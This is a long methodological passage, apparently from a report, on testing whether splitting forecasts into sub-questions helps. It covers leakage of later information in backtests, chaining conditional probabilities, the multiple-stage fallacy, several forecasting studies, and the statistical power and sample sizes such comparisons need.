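A judge who makes one search for the whole question sees leaked information 2% of the time. If ten workers each make one search, at least one sees it 18% of the time.

These rates are realistic for unfiltered pages. In El Lahib and colleagues' audit, 10 to 20 Google searches per question revealed the answer to 41% of questions. If each search had the same independent chance of revealing the answer, that chance would be between 2.6% and 5.1%. Real searches aren't independent, since ten queries about the central bank may keep finding the same updated page, which makes the difference between the two groups smaller. Narrow queries may make it larger, because a worker who asks what the bank did in June is more likely to find the answer than one who asks about interest rates in general.

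Even rare leaks can make splitting a question appear to improve forecasts. Suppose splitting has no effect of its own, so both groups would score 0.24 without leaks, and a leak improves the score on a question to 0.11. The group with one search then improves by 0.02 × 0.13 = 0.003 on average, and the group with ten improves by 0.18 × 0.13 = 0.023. The split forecasts appear 0.02 better solely because of the leaks.

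The leak is also harder to notice in a decomposition. A worker who has read about the June decision may report only that a cut by June is 97% likely. The worker who combines the answers sees that number but not its source, and anyone reading the final forecast will probably attribute its accuracy to the decomposition.

Leakage can distort a comparison even when it affects both groups equally. If memory moves every forecast 30% of the way to the outcome, each Brier score shrinks to 0.7² = 49% of what it would be without leakage, and so does the difference between the two groups. The experiment could then fail to detect a real improvement from splitting.

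### Giving both groups the same evidence

The first control is to let both groups search only a frozen set of relevant pages saved before the event. For a past event, the experimenter can use an existing archive of dated copies. El Lahib and colleagues recommend such snapshots but did not test them. Freezing the collection keeps out later information, but the experimenter still needs a search method that doesn't rank pages by their present importance.

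The saved search results should include results for queries from both groups, so that the collection doesn't favour one. In their comparison of filters, Ma and colleagues saved the search results for each question and answered any new query with the closest keyword matches from those results. If a decomposition experiment saved only the results of whole-question searches, the workers on sub-questions would not have the pages they need.

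Both groups also need the same total number of searches and results per question. If ten workers get one search each, the judge working on the whole question should get ten. This matters even with frozen documents, because a group that reads more of a collection is more likely to find a page that leaks later facts. At Ma and colleagues' rate of 1.37% per result, and again assuming independence, four searches with five results each would return at least one later fact 24% of the time, and ten such searches 50% of the time. Many of those facts would be irrelevant to the answer.

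Equal budgets don't guarantee equal leakage, since the two groups send different queries. The experimenter should log every page the groups read and have someone check the pages for leaks without knowing which group read them. If either group saw a page that reveals the answer, the experimenter should drop the question for both, so that the groups still have the same questions. Events that happened leave more traces online than events that didn't, so the remaining questions may have a higher share of "no" answers than the original set.

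Every worker also needs to know the forecast date. A worker asked only "What is the inflation rate?" will give the latest figure they can find or remember. It also helps to run both groups without search. If the advantage of splitting disappears, it came from the documents found by search, and the experimenter should read them before concluding that the workers gathered evidence better. An advantage that survives all these checks is still worth testing on events that haven't happened yet.

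### Human judges who remember the event

The same controls can't remove what a human judge remembers. Someone who followed the news in June knows whether the central bank cut its rate, and asking them to forget is unlikely to work better than it does with models. Asking judges whether they remember the outcome will catch some cases but probably not all. When GPT-5 had said it didn't know the answer to one of Qian and colleagues' questions, it still answered correctly 61% of the time. A person may also have a feeling about an outcome without remembering where it came from.

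With human judges, the bias can favour the undivided question and make splitting look worse than it is. A judge who reads the full question about the central bank may recognise the event, while a worker who sees only the January employment figures may not.

The simplest way to avoid testing judges on outcomes they remember is to use obscure events, such as a regional election in a country none of them follow. As with fact-checked claims, judges should answer once before they get any help. The experimenter can compare these first answers with the forecasts of a forecasting platform's users on the forecast date. If the judges' first answers are clearly more accurate, many of the judges probably remember the outcomes. The experimenter can then drop the questions on which the first answers were suspiciously good, but should do so for both groups and before looking at the final forecasts.

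## Splitting a forecast into sub-questions

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely a bill now in committee is to become law this year. One worker could answer the whole question, or several could each answer a part of it. The experimenter can combine the parts by multiplying the chances of successive steps, adding up the chances of different scenarios, or asking someone to read all the partial answers and make a judgment.

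### Multiplying the steps

The bill has to get through the committee, pass a vote on the floor and receive the president's signature. One worker gives it a 70% chance in committee. Another gives it 60% on the floor, assuming that the committee approves it, and a third gives the signature 90%, assuming both earlier steps succeed. Writing $C$, $F$ and $S$ for the three steps, the forecast is:

$$P(C, F, S) = P(C)\,P(F \mid C)\,P(S \mid C, F) = 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.378$$

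The formula fails if the later probabilities aren't conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If the experimenter asks the third worker only whether the president will sign the bill this year, the correct answer is 37.8%, because a bill that fails earlier never reaches the president. The correct answer for whether it will pass on the floor is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Multiplying these answers gives 0.7 × 0.42 × 0.378, or about 11%, although no worker made a mistake. Workers who see only their own sub-question can't notice the problem, so each sub-question has to state which earlier steps to assume.

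Small errors in the same direction also build up. If each worker's figure is a tenth too low (63%, 54% and 81%), the product is 27.6%, more than a quarter too low.

### Adding up the scenarios

The chain gives the probability that the bill becomes law by this one route. But if the committee blocks the bill, its supporters might still add the text to a spending bill. If $q$ is the chance that the committee approves the bill, $p_1$ the chance that it becomes law if the committee does, and $p_0$ the chance if it doesn't, then:

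$$p = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0$$

Here $q$ is 0.7 and $p_1$ is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If a blocked proposal still has a 20% chance through the spending bill, $p_0$ is 0.2 and the total is 0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 43.8%. The chain left out this route, which implicitly set $p_0$ to zero.

The scenarios must cover every possibility without overlapping. Three yes-or-no events give eight scenarios and six give 64, so in practice someone has to decide which ones to ignore.

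### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some people distrust long chains of sub-questions because they tend to produce very low probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger jefftk quotes and replies to his argument in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

Yudkowsky first argues that people multiply unconditional probabilities, and that even people who know better find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early steps succeeded. Suppose a bill faces four votes. It is equally likely to have strong hidden support, which gives it a 90% chance of winning each vote, or weak support, which gives it a 30% chance. Taken alone, each vote has a 60% chance of success, and 0.6⁴ is 13%. But each victory is evidence of strong support, so the chance of winning the next vote rises from 60% to 75%, 84% and then 88%. The product of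 these conditional probabilities is 33%.

His second point is that people forget alternative routes to the same outcome. His third is that they avoid giving extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough steps. If ten steps each have a 99% chance, the whole chain has about a 90% chance, but a cautious person who says 90% for each step ends up with about 35%.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 outlined "six stages of doom" awaiting Donald Trump in the race for the Republican nomination, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that Silver's team initially gave Trump a 2% chance. A 50% chance of getting through each of six stages would give 1.6%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver imagined the later stages using his existing view of Trump, instead of the view he would have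 held after watching Trump win the earlier ones.

Silver later admitted the mistake, but *We didn't just get unlucky*, a 2016 discussion post, quotes him as saying that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. By that standard, the chained estimate was at least five times too low, though Trump's victory would still have been a surprise. That victory alone isn't enough to determine which figure was right.

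Yudkowsky's other example was jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that a person frozen after death could later be revived. jefftk replied that all his figures were conditional and that he knew of no alternative route worth including. He also denied wanting a low answer, since he had hoped to sign up. But he concedes that it is hard to imagine the early steps succeeding and fully absorb what that would imply, and he considers this a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

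More generally, he argues that two bad examples don't show that the method usually fails. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can observe thousands of visitors at each step, so each rate is automatically conditional on the earlier steps, whereas a forecaster has no such record for a one-off bill.

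Splitting a forecast into scenarios can produce the opposite error. If someone lists ten independent routes to an event and cautiously gives each a 5% chance, the event appears to have a 40% chance. In an oversight scheme, an expert could therefore lower a forecast by proposing more steps or raise it by proposing more routes. The experimenter can limit this by fixing the split before telling the experts which side to defend.

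Researchers can test whether multiplied forecasts are too low in practice. If the multiplied forecasts for 200 bills average 15% but 30% of the bills pass, the forecasts were too low on average. Running the same test on undivided forecasts would show whether splitting the question caused the error.

### FutureSearch's comparison

Bosse and colleagues had a model combine the sub-question forecasts by judgment instead of a formula. They randomly sampled 500 of the 1,499 questions that FutureSearch's models had written, and had a model with web access write three to five informative sub-questions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast from the original research plus all the material on the sub-questions. In the comparison condition, it had only the original research.

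| | With sub-questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.132 | 0.141 |
| 95% interval | 0.115 to 0.149 | 0.122 to 0.161 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| Refinement (higher is better) | 0.083 | 0.091 |

Bosse and colleagues call the improvement significant. They tested it by drawing 10,000 sets of 500 questions from the sample, allowing repeats, and the forecasts with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of the sets. This is encouraging, but it falls just short of the usual 95% standard even for a one-sided test, and confirming such a small improvement probably takes more than 500 questions.

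The two conditions also differed in ways unrelated to splitting. Most of the original research took place on 21 October 2025 and the research on the sub-questions on 23 October, with some retries on 27 October. The forecasts with sub-questions could therefore draw on two more days of news, and by then some of the events could already have happened. They also drew on several times as much research. The experiment was meant to show that extra effort improves forecasts on this question set, so this difference doesn't matter for that purpose. Showing that splitting helps would require a third condition, with the same effort spent on the undivided question on the same days.

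The last two rows of the table suggest that the improvement came from better calibration. Calibration error is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, and refinement is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The Brier score is the calibration error minus the refinement, plus a constant that depends only on the questions. Sub-questions reduced the calibration error by 0.018 but also reduced refinement by 0.008.

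Later news should mainly help a forecaster tell which events will happen, so the drop in refinement counts somewhat against the two-day delay as the explanation for the gain. For the same reason, it counts against better evidence from the sub-questions. Perhaps the additional material made Gemini less overconfident. If so, a program that adjusts the undivided forecasts to match past frequencies might achieve the same gain without sub-questions. Both measures depend on sorting the forecasts into ten groups, so with 500 questions these differences are rough estimates.

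### An older study in which splitting did worse

An older model, Google's PaLM 2, gave the opposite result. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested it on questions from a prediction market for Google employees. Its training data ended in July 2022, and the researchers set the forecast date to 1 August 2022, when 78 events in their main set were open. In the "Breakdown" condition, the model listed sequences of events that would lead to the outcome and sequences that would prevent it, then read both lists and gave one probability.

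| | Plain prompt | Breakdown | Employees' market |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 0.122 | 0.190 | 0.133 |
| Events that happened | 0.341 | 0.238 | 0.259 |
| Events that didn't happen | 0.050 | 0.173 | 0.090 |

Breakdown had a much worse Brier score than the plain prompt on both the main set of events and a second set (on the second, 0.182 for Breakdown and 0.106 for the plain prompt). Judging by the figures, about a quarter of the events in the main set happened, so always answering 25% would have scored roughly 0.19, about the same as Breakdown.

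Pratt and colleagues attribute the plain prompt's success to PaLM 2's tendency to give low probabilities. The model also gave low probabilities when they reworded each event as its opposite. Its forecasts for the original events averaged 25%, but its forecasts for the opposites implied an average of 40% for those same events. Just asking it to give reasons before answering also raised its forecasts, so some of the increase under Breakdown may not have come from splitting.

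To correct for the many events that didn't happen, they averaged the second and third rows of the table. By this measure Breakdown nearly catches up, at 0.205 against 0.196. But the correction favors forecasts that overstate probabilities. If a quarter of the events happen, a forecaster with no other information should say 25%, which scores 0.313 on the corrected measure, but saying 50% scores a better 0.25. The near tie is therefore weak evidence that Breakdown was almost as accurate.

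Splitting raised the forecasts here, whereas the multiple-stage fallacy would have lowered them. The model never multiplied anything, and reading a list of ways an event could happen may have made the event seem more likely. PaLM 2 is far behind current models, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do. But it shows that a change in the average forecast can look like a change in skill.

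### Recombining human judgments by formula

In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) tested formulas on 96 participants in Spain. In April 2019, the participants made three forecasts about the next 30 days: whether Theresa May would call an election, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court tournament.

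Participants first gave a direct probability. They then estimated $b$, the lowest chance of success at which the person would act, and $c$, the chance that the action would succeed. Finally, they gave the direct probability again. The researchers combined $b$ and $c$ into a new forecast in four ways. The table shows the results for a participant who thinks May would call an election only if she had at least a 60% chance of winning, and that her actual chance is 30%.

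| Rule | Forecast that she acts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict expected utility | 100% if $c > b$, 0% if $c < b$, 50% if equal | 0% |
| Ratio | $c/(b+c)$ | 33% |
| Logit | $e^c/(e^b+e^c)$ | 43% |
| Adversarial risk analysis | The chance that $c$ exceeds $b$, given uncertainty about both | Depends on how much the participant knows |

The last three rules had better Brier scores than the direct forecasts, with 95% credible intervals that excluded zero. Strict expected utility did worse because it always gives a probability of 0 or 1, which gets the worst possible score when it is wrong.

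The successful rules may have worked mainly by making the forecasts less extreme. The logit rule can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%. This helps people who would otherwise be confidently wrong. Gomez and colleagues observe that the rules helped the weakest forecasters and harmed the best. About half the recombined forecasts still scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. A useful control would have moved the direct forecasts the same distance towards 50% without using $b$ and $c$.

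The experiment's 288 forecasts also covered only three events. A rule that happened to move most forecasts towards the right answer on two of them would look good but might fail on the next three events.

Thinking about the parts may also have improved the direct forecasts. About 30% of them changed the second time, and those improved by 0.05 in Brier score on average. But the study had no group that reconsidered its forecasts without splitting them, so a second look alone might explain the improvement.

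### Finding the right sub-questions

Splitting can only help if the sub-questions matter to the answer. Learning whether the committee approved the bill would change the forecast from 43.8% to either 54% or 20%. On average, this would improve the Brier score by:

$$q(1-q)(p_1-p_0)^2 = 0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.34^2 = 0.024$$

A sub-question is worth little if its answer is nearly certain or if both answers lead to similar forecasts. The formula gives the benefit of knowing the answer. A worker who only forecasts the answer provides less benefit, and may provide none if the main forecaster has already taken the committee into account.

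Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measured how well eight language models choose sub-questions. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each model wrote one sub-question that should resolve within a given 30-day window. The score depends on how far the market price moved when the sub-question resolved. If the average price was $p$ in the 24 hours before and $p'$ in the 24 hours after, the score in bits is:

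$$p'\log_2\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log_2\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

| | Average score | Equivalent price move from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Moment of the largest move, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 bits | To about 71% |
| Best model, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 bits | To about 57% |
| A random moment | 0.007 bits | To about 55% |

Only three of the eight models did significantly better than picking a moment at random. No forecaster could reach the hindsight figure, because many large moves come from surprises.

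Small differences in wording can greatly change a sub-question's score. One market question was whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre. Claude Opus 4.6's sub-question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market, so the first sub-question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when the price had already adjusted, and the second scored 0.002 bits.

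These scores are reliable only as averages over many questions. If the committee approves the bill, the market shows $p_1$ but not what the price would have been after a rejection. Unrelated news can also move the price on the same day.

In a second test, Dai and colleagues gave three other models the sub-questions and their actual answers. With sub-questions from Claude Opus 4.6, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. The test deliberately used information that became available only later, so a real forecaster, who has to guess the answers, should expect a smaller gain.

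*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models can name in advance the facts their own forecasts will depend on. For each of 59 college basketball games, a model read scouting reports and predicted which factual questions its forecasts would differ on. It then made nine forecasts of the game, each from a different pair of reports. For every pair of forecasts, the researchers had a model extract the factual questions on which the two differed, then grouped questions that meant the same thing.

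Only 13.4% of the groups contained both a predicted question and one that came from the forecasts. Shuffling the labels "predicted" and "found" at random would have given an overlap of 39.2%. On 15 Metaculus questions, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. Before one game, for example, the model predicted a dispute over free throws, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match. When the researchers asked for more specific questions, the gap to the shuffled figure narrowed by about a third, but the overlap didn't improve.

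Most of these results come from small models, and in the Metaculus part the model that made the predictions wasn't given the web pages behind the forecasts. The test also counts only points of disagreement, so it can miss useful sub-questions. If all the forecasts of an airline's bankruptcy agree that its cash is running out, the test doesn't count cash, although it may decide the outcome. The result still suggests a different way to choose sub-questions, by first making several undivided forecasts and then sending workers to investigate the facts on which the forecasts differ. Reber and colleagues didn't test whether this improves forecasts.

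### What the final outcome reveals about the steps

If the bill fails, the outcome alone doesn't show which worker was wrong. The table gives the Brier score for each forecast in the three-step chain, excluding the spending bill.

| What happens | Chance | Committee (70%) | Floor (60%) | Signature (90%) | Becomes law (37.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee blocks it | 30% | 0.49 | No score | No score | 0.143 |
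| Floor rejects it | 28% | 0.09 | 0.36 | No score | 0.143 |
| President refuses to sign | 4.2% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.143 |
| It becomes law | 37.8% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.387 |

The final forecast gets the same score whichever of the three kinds of failure occurs. Errors can also cancel out and leave a good final forecast. If the true chances were 90% in committee and 70% for the signature, two workers would each be wrong by 20 percentage points, but the product would still be exactly right. Experimenters should therefore record how each step turned out and score each step's forecast separately.

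Even then, many conditional sub-questions never get an answer. If the committee blocks the bill, nobody finds out how the floor would have voted, and the experimenter has to annul the two later sub-questions. Out of 100 such bills, all can be used to score the committee forecasts, but only 70 can be used for the floor forecasts and 42 for the signature forecasts. With six steps that each succeed 70% of the time, the last sub-question gets an answer in only 17% of cases. Scoring a sub-question as "no" when its condition wasn't met would be wrong, because it would penalize a worker for something they were told to assume.

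*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using scores on related sub-questions as an extra reward in training, since a model that understands an election should also do well on questions about polls and alliances. In one version, the sub-questions are written after the event, when it is clear what mattered. That may be acceptable for training, but in a backtest the choice of sub-questions could give away the outcome.

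Even when the sub-forecasts score well, the final forecast can be poor because whoever combines them weighs them badly. To tell whether the sub-forecasts or the weighing is at fault, the experimenter can wait until the sub-questions have resolved, then give the true answers to a new forecaster who doesn't know the main outcome. If the final forecasts improve a lot, the workers' sub-forecasts were the main problem. If they barely improve, either the sub-questions were irrelevant or the forecaster didn't know how to use the answers.

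## How many questions a comparison needs

FutureSearch's sub-questions lowered the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, but even with 500 questions the result fell just short of the usual standard of evidence. An experimenter can avoid many such unclear results by calculating beforehand how many questions the comparison needs.

The calculation starts from the smallest difference worth detecting between the two schemes. At a 5% significance level, a test wrongly reports a difference in 5% of experiments where the schemes are equally good. Statistical power is the chance that the experiment detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, so one experiment in five will miss a real difference of that size.

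A measured gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 from zero. The experimenter therefore needs enough questions to make the standard error no more than the true gap divided by 2.8.

### Separate questions for each arm

Suppose one group of judges answers one set of questions and another group answers a different set. If the schemes have true accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the number of questions per arm is:

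$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,[a_1(1-a_1)+a_2(1-a_2)]}{(a_1-a_2)^2}$$

For accuracies of 70% and 60%, this gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24)/0.01, or about 353 questions per arm and 706 in total. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions, so distinguishing 70% from 65% takes 1,372 per arm, while distinguishing 70% from 50% takes 90.

### McNemar's test

If both arms answer the same questions, only the questions on which one scheme is right and the other wrong can show which is better. McNemar's test uses just these. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applied it because every condition in the study used the same 164 programming problems. If $b$ is the number of questions that only scheme A got right and $c$ the number that only scheme B got right, the test statistic is:

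$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The difference is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84. Suppose A is right on 70% of questions and B on 60%, and exactly one of them is right on 30%. Then A alone is right on 20% and B alone on 10%. With a disagreement share $d$ and an accuracy gap $g$, the required number of questions is:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}$$

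For $d = 0.3$ and $g = 0.1$, this is about 233 questions. The experimenter should expect about 70 disagreements, 47 in A's favour and 23 in B's. The narrowest split of 70 that would still be significant is 44 to 26.

The saving depends on how often the schemes fail on the same questions:

| Questions on which exactly one scheme is right | Questions needed for 70% against 60% |
|---|---|
| 46% (errors unrelated) | 358 |
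| 30% | 233 |
| 20% | 154 |
| 10% (B is never right alone) | 76 |

Because both arms use the same questions, even the top row requires only half as many different questions as separate sets would. With 30% disagreement between the arms and only the 49 trees of Ought's film-review experiment, the gap would have to be about 21 points for the comparison to be likely to detect it.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed in 40 comparisons between language models. The formula for separate questions gave a median of 2.15 times as many questions per arm as the paired formula, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Kotawala also drew samples of the recommended size from three real comparisons, and McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples.

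Human judges will probably save less than this. Someone who has already judged a claim can't judge it afresh under the other scheme, so the two verdicts have to come from different people. Some disagreements will then reflect differences between the people rather than between the schemes.

### Comparing Brier scores

For forecasts, the experimenter compares the two schemes' squared errors on each question. If one scheme states $p$, the other states $q$, and $y$ is the outcome (1 or 0), the difference is:

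$$(p-y)^2-(q-y)^2 = p^2-q^2-2y(p-q) = (p-q)(p+q-2y)$$

Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.5. One scheme states $q = 0.5$ and always scores 0.25. The other is off by 0.1 and states $p = 0.6$, so it scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't. The difference is therefore −0.09 half the time and +0.11 half the time. Its average is 0.01 and its standard deviation is 0.1, ten times as large. The number of questions is:

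$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.1^2}{0.01^2} = 784$$

An error of ten percentage points on every question is serious, but detecting it reliably takes hundreds of questions. The experiment would need 3,136 questions to detect a five-point error and 196 to detect a 20-point error.

When the true probability is $\pi$, the variance of the difference is $4\pi(1-\pi)(p-q)^2$. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) derive the same formula for comparing an AI forecaster with a prediction market. A question on which the two forecasts agree adds no noise, but also no information about which forecaster is better. They calculate that 348 questions are enough to detect a true advantage of 0.02 in Brier score if the forecaster typically differs from the market by 0.15, and that an advantage of 0.01 takes 1,392. These figures assume a one-sided test, which only looks for an advantage over the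 market. A two-sided test would need about 27% more questions.

They also simulated 350 forecasts by each of several artificial forecasters. Three had better information than the market but beat it by only 0.003 to 0.005, and none of their leads was significant.

### Luck and skill in a prediction tournament

In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) asks how often the winner of a forecasting tournament is the best forecaster. The mathematics department at the University of York runs such tournaments for football championships, and MacKay won the first, in 2010. Over 64 matches, his average score was 0.002 better than that of a colleague who had simply used the bookmakers' odds, and he concludes that he probably got lucky.

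Nobody knows the true probability $\pi$ of a football result, but $4\pi(1-\pi)$ is never more than 1. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by $\delta$ (the root mean square of the differences), the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores over $N$ questions is therefore limited:

$$\sigma \le \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{N}}$$

MacKay's example has 100 questions and forecasters who typically differ by 0.1. The standard deviation is then at most 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is hard to explain by luck. A smaller gap may still reflect skill, but 100 questions are too few to establish it.

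He also considers a forecaster who is off by 0.1 on every question and a rival who knows the true probabilities. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. The better forecaster therefore usually wins, but the lead would be statistically significant only about 17% of the time with 100 questions and about half the time with 400.

The bound helps interpret FutureSearch's gap of 0.009 on 500 questions. If the forecasts with and without sub-questions typically differed by 0.1, the standard deviation of the gap is at most 0.0045, so the gap is at least about two standard deviations. If they typically differed by 0.15, the standard deviation is at most 0.0067, and the gap could be as little as 1.3 standard deviations. The resampling figure of 94.4% from Bosse and colleagues corresponds to about 1.6 standard deviations.

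If the true gap is also 0.009, a new experiment would need about 1,550 questions to have 80% power, slightly more than the 1,499 in FutureSearch's full set. If each arm had its own questions, it would need about 8,400 per arm. Both numbers may be too low, because the gaps people notice tend to be inflated by chance.

The 95% intervals of the two Brier scores overlap heavily, but that is weak evidence against a real difference. Most of each interval's width comes from which questions were in the sample and how they turned out, and both sets of forecasts were for the same questions. *AIA Forecaster* describes a forecaster who is always 1% closer to the truth than a rival. Comparing separate intervals could easily miss this, but a test on the question-by-question differences can detect it. The report subtracts the average difference from every question's difference, so that the new average is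 zero, then draws 10,000 samples from the result to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one.

### Questions that share an event or a judge

The formulas assume that every question provides independent evidence, but one event can settle many questions, as an election can in a backtest. FutureSearch's set of 1,499 questions includes 121 about Gaza war diplomacy and 61 about oversight of Iran's nuclear programme. Bosse and colleagues found no duplicates and rated most pairs of questions within a topic as completely different, but a single ceasefire could still settle dozens of the Gaza questions.

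Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The experimenter first puts related questions into groups. If $d_i$ is the difference between the schemes on question $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average difference, the standard error of the average is:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group}}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

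The formula adds up the deviations in each group, then squares the sum. If five questions about one election each deviate by +0.1, the group contributes 0.5² = 0.25. The five questions would contribute only 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 if they were treated as independent. When the deviations within groups are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. The questions therefore provided about as much evidence as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

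For planning, the experimenter can multiply the number of questions by the design effect, where $m$ is the average group size and $r$ is the correlation between differences within a group:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)r$$

Even a weak correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, the 12,032 questions fell into 14 subjects and the correlation was 0.036. The design effect was 31.5, which raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621. With so few groups, the estimate of the correlation is uncertain, so spreading the questions over many unrelated events is better than relying on the correction.

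Verdicts on the same question also form a group, so if three people judge each of 100 claims, treating the 300 verdicts as independent would make the standard error too small. The same applies to one person's verdicts on different claims, because a credulous judge may be credulous every time. In the COVID-19 debates, 51 judges produced 448 sessions, so the sessions were grouped by judge as well as by claim. Giving each person fewer claims reduces this problem but requires recruiting and training more people.

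### Errors in the answer key

Independent errors in a yes-or-no key multiply the measured gap by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the key error rate. Because the sample size depends on the square of the gap, it grows by roughly:

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

With $e = 0.1$ this is about 1.6. Accuracies of 70% and 60% become 66% and 58%, and a design with separate question sets needs 573 questions per arm instead of 353. In the paired design, the schemes still disagree on 30% of the questions, because an error in the answer key only swaps which scheme is marked correct. But the gap falls to eight points, so the required number of questions rises from 233 to 365.

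Improving the answer key can cost less than adding questions. If three independent experts lower the answer key's error rate from 10% to 2.8%, the number of claims needed falls from 365 to about 261. This saves money only if two more expert opinions on each of the 261 claims cost less than finding and judging another 104 claims.

### Gaining power without more questions

Pairing is the easiest improvement to make, and with AI workers it takes almost no extra effort. With human workers, the experimenter needs enough people that no one sees the same question twice, and has to stop participants in different arms from discussing the questions. Pairing also makes each bad question more damaging, since an ambiguous claim takes up time in both arms.

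If the arms answer different questions, the experimenter can adjust for difficulty by subtracting the crowd's Brier score on each question from the scheme's. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) specified a similar measure in advance, the difference between a forecaster's score and the crowd median's. If each scheme's score typically differs from the crowd's by 0.15, this adjustment could reduce the number of questions needed to detect a gap of 0.009 between schemes from 8,400 per arm to roughly 4,400. It requires a crowd forecast made at the same time as the schemes' forecasts.

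This adjustment has no effect in a paired comparison, because the crowd's score is the same for both schemes and cancels out. Scoring the schemes against the crowd's forecast instead of the outcome would remove more noise, but it would bring back the problem of the provisional score.

Numerical questions carry more information than yes-or-no questions. Suppose next month's inflation rate is normally distributed with a mean of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points. One scheme correctly estimates the mean at 3.0% and the other estimates 3.1%. If the question is whether inflation will exceed 3.0%, their forecasts would be 50% and about 60%, and the experimenter would need around 800 such questions to tell the schemes apart. If the schemes forecast the rate itself and the experimenter compares squared errors, about 500 questions are enough.

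An error of 0.1 means something different for inflation than for the number of protests in Niger, so the experimenter has to put the errors on a common scale. One extreme outcome can also dominate the average error. If workers state whole distributions instead of single numbers, the choice of scoring rule matters too. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) measures the power of such rules, which is how often they detect an incorrect distribution at the 5% significance level.

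### Why repeated runs do not replace new questions

An AI worker may give different answers to the same question on different runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from using one set of questions instead of another equally good one. Averaging the scores from ten runs on the same questions reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise.

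Miller's sample-size formula shows how much this helps. If scheme A answers each question $K_A$ times and scheme B answers it $K_B$ times, then:

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{g^2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the schemes' prediction noise, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the schemes' true difference varies from question to question. More runs don't reduce $\omega^2$. In Miller's example, $\omega^2$ is 1/9, both noise terms are 1/6 and there are 198 questions. Going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6 points, the same as asking 792 questions once each. Ten runs on 198 questions produce 1,980 answers per scheme. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would produce the same number of answers and lower the detectable gap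 to about 4.2 points.

Forecasts have a further source of noise, the outcome itself. In the example that needed 784 questions, one scheme always forecast 50% and the other always forecast 60%. All the noise came from whether each event happened, and each event has only one outcome, so running the schemes again would not reduce it.

The experimenter also has to score each repeated run separately and then average the scores. MacKay notes that the average of several forecasts scores better than the forecasts do on average, so averaging the forecasts first would test a different scheme, one that combines several runs. Making the model less random so that fewer runs are needed is also risky. In one of Miller's examples, having the model always give its most likely answer removes the prediction noise but triples the variation between questions.

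Using several human judges per question serves the same purpose as repeated runs. A second judge is worthwhile if good questions are scarce or expensive to prepare. Otherwise, that judge's time is better spent on a new question.

### Stating the analysis in advance

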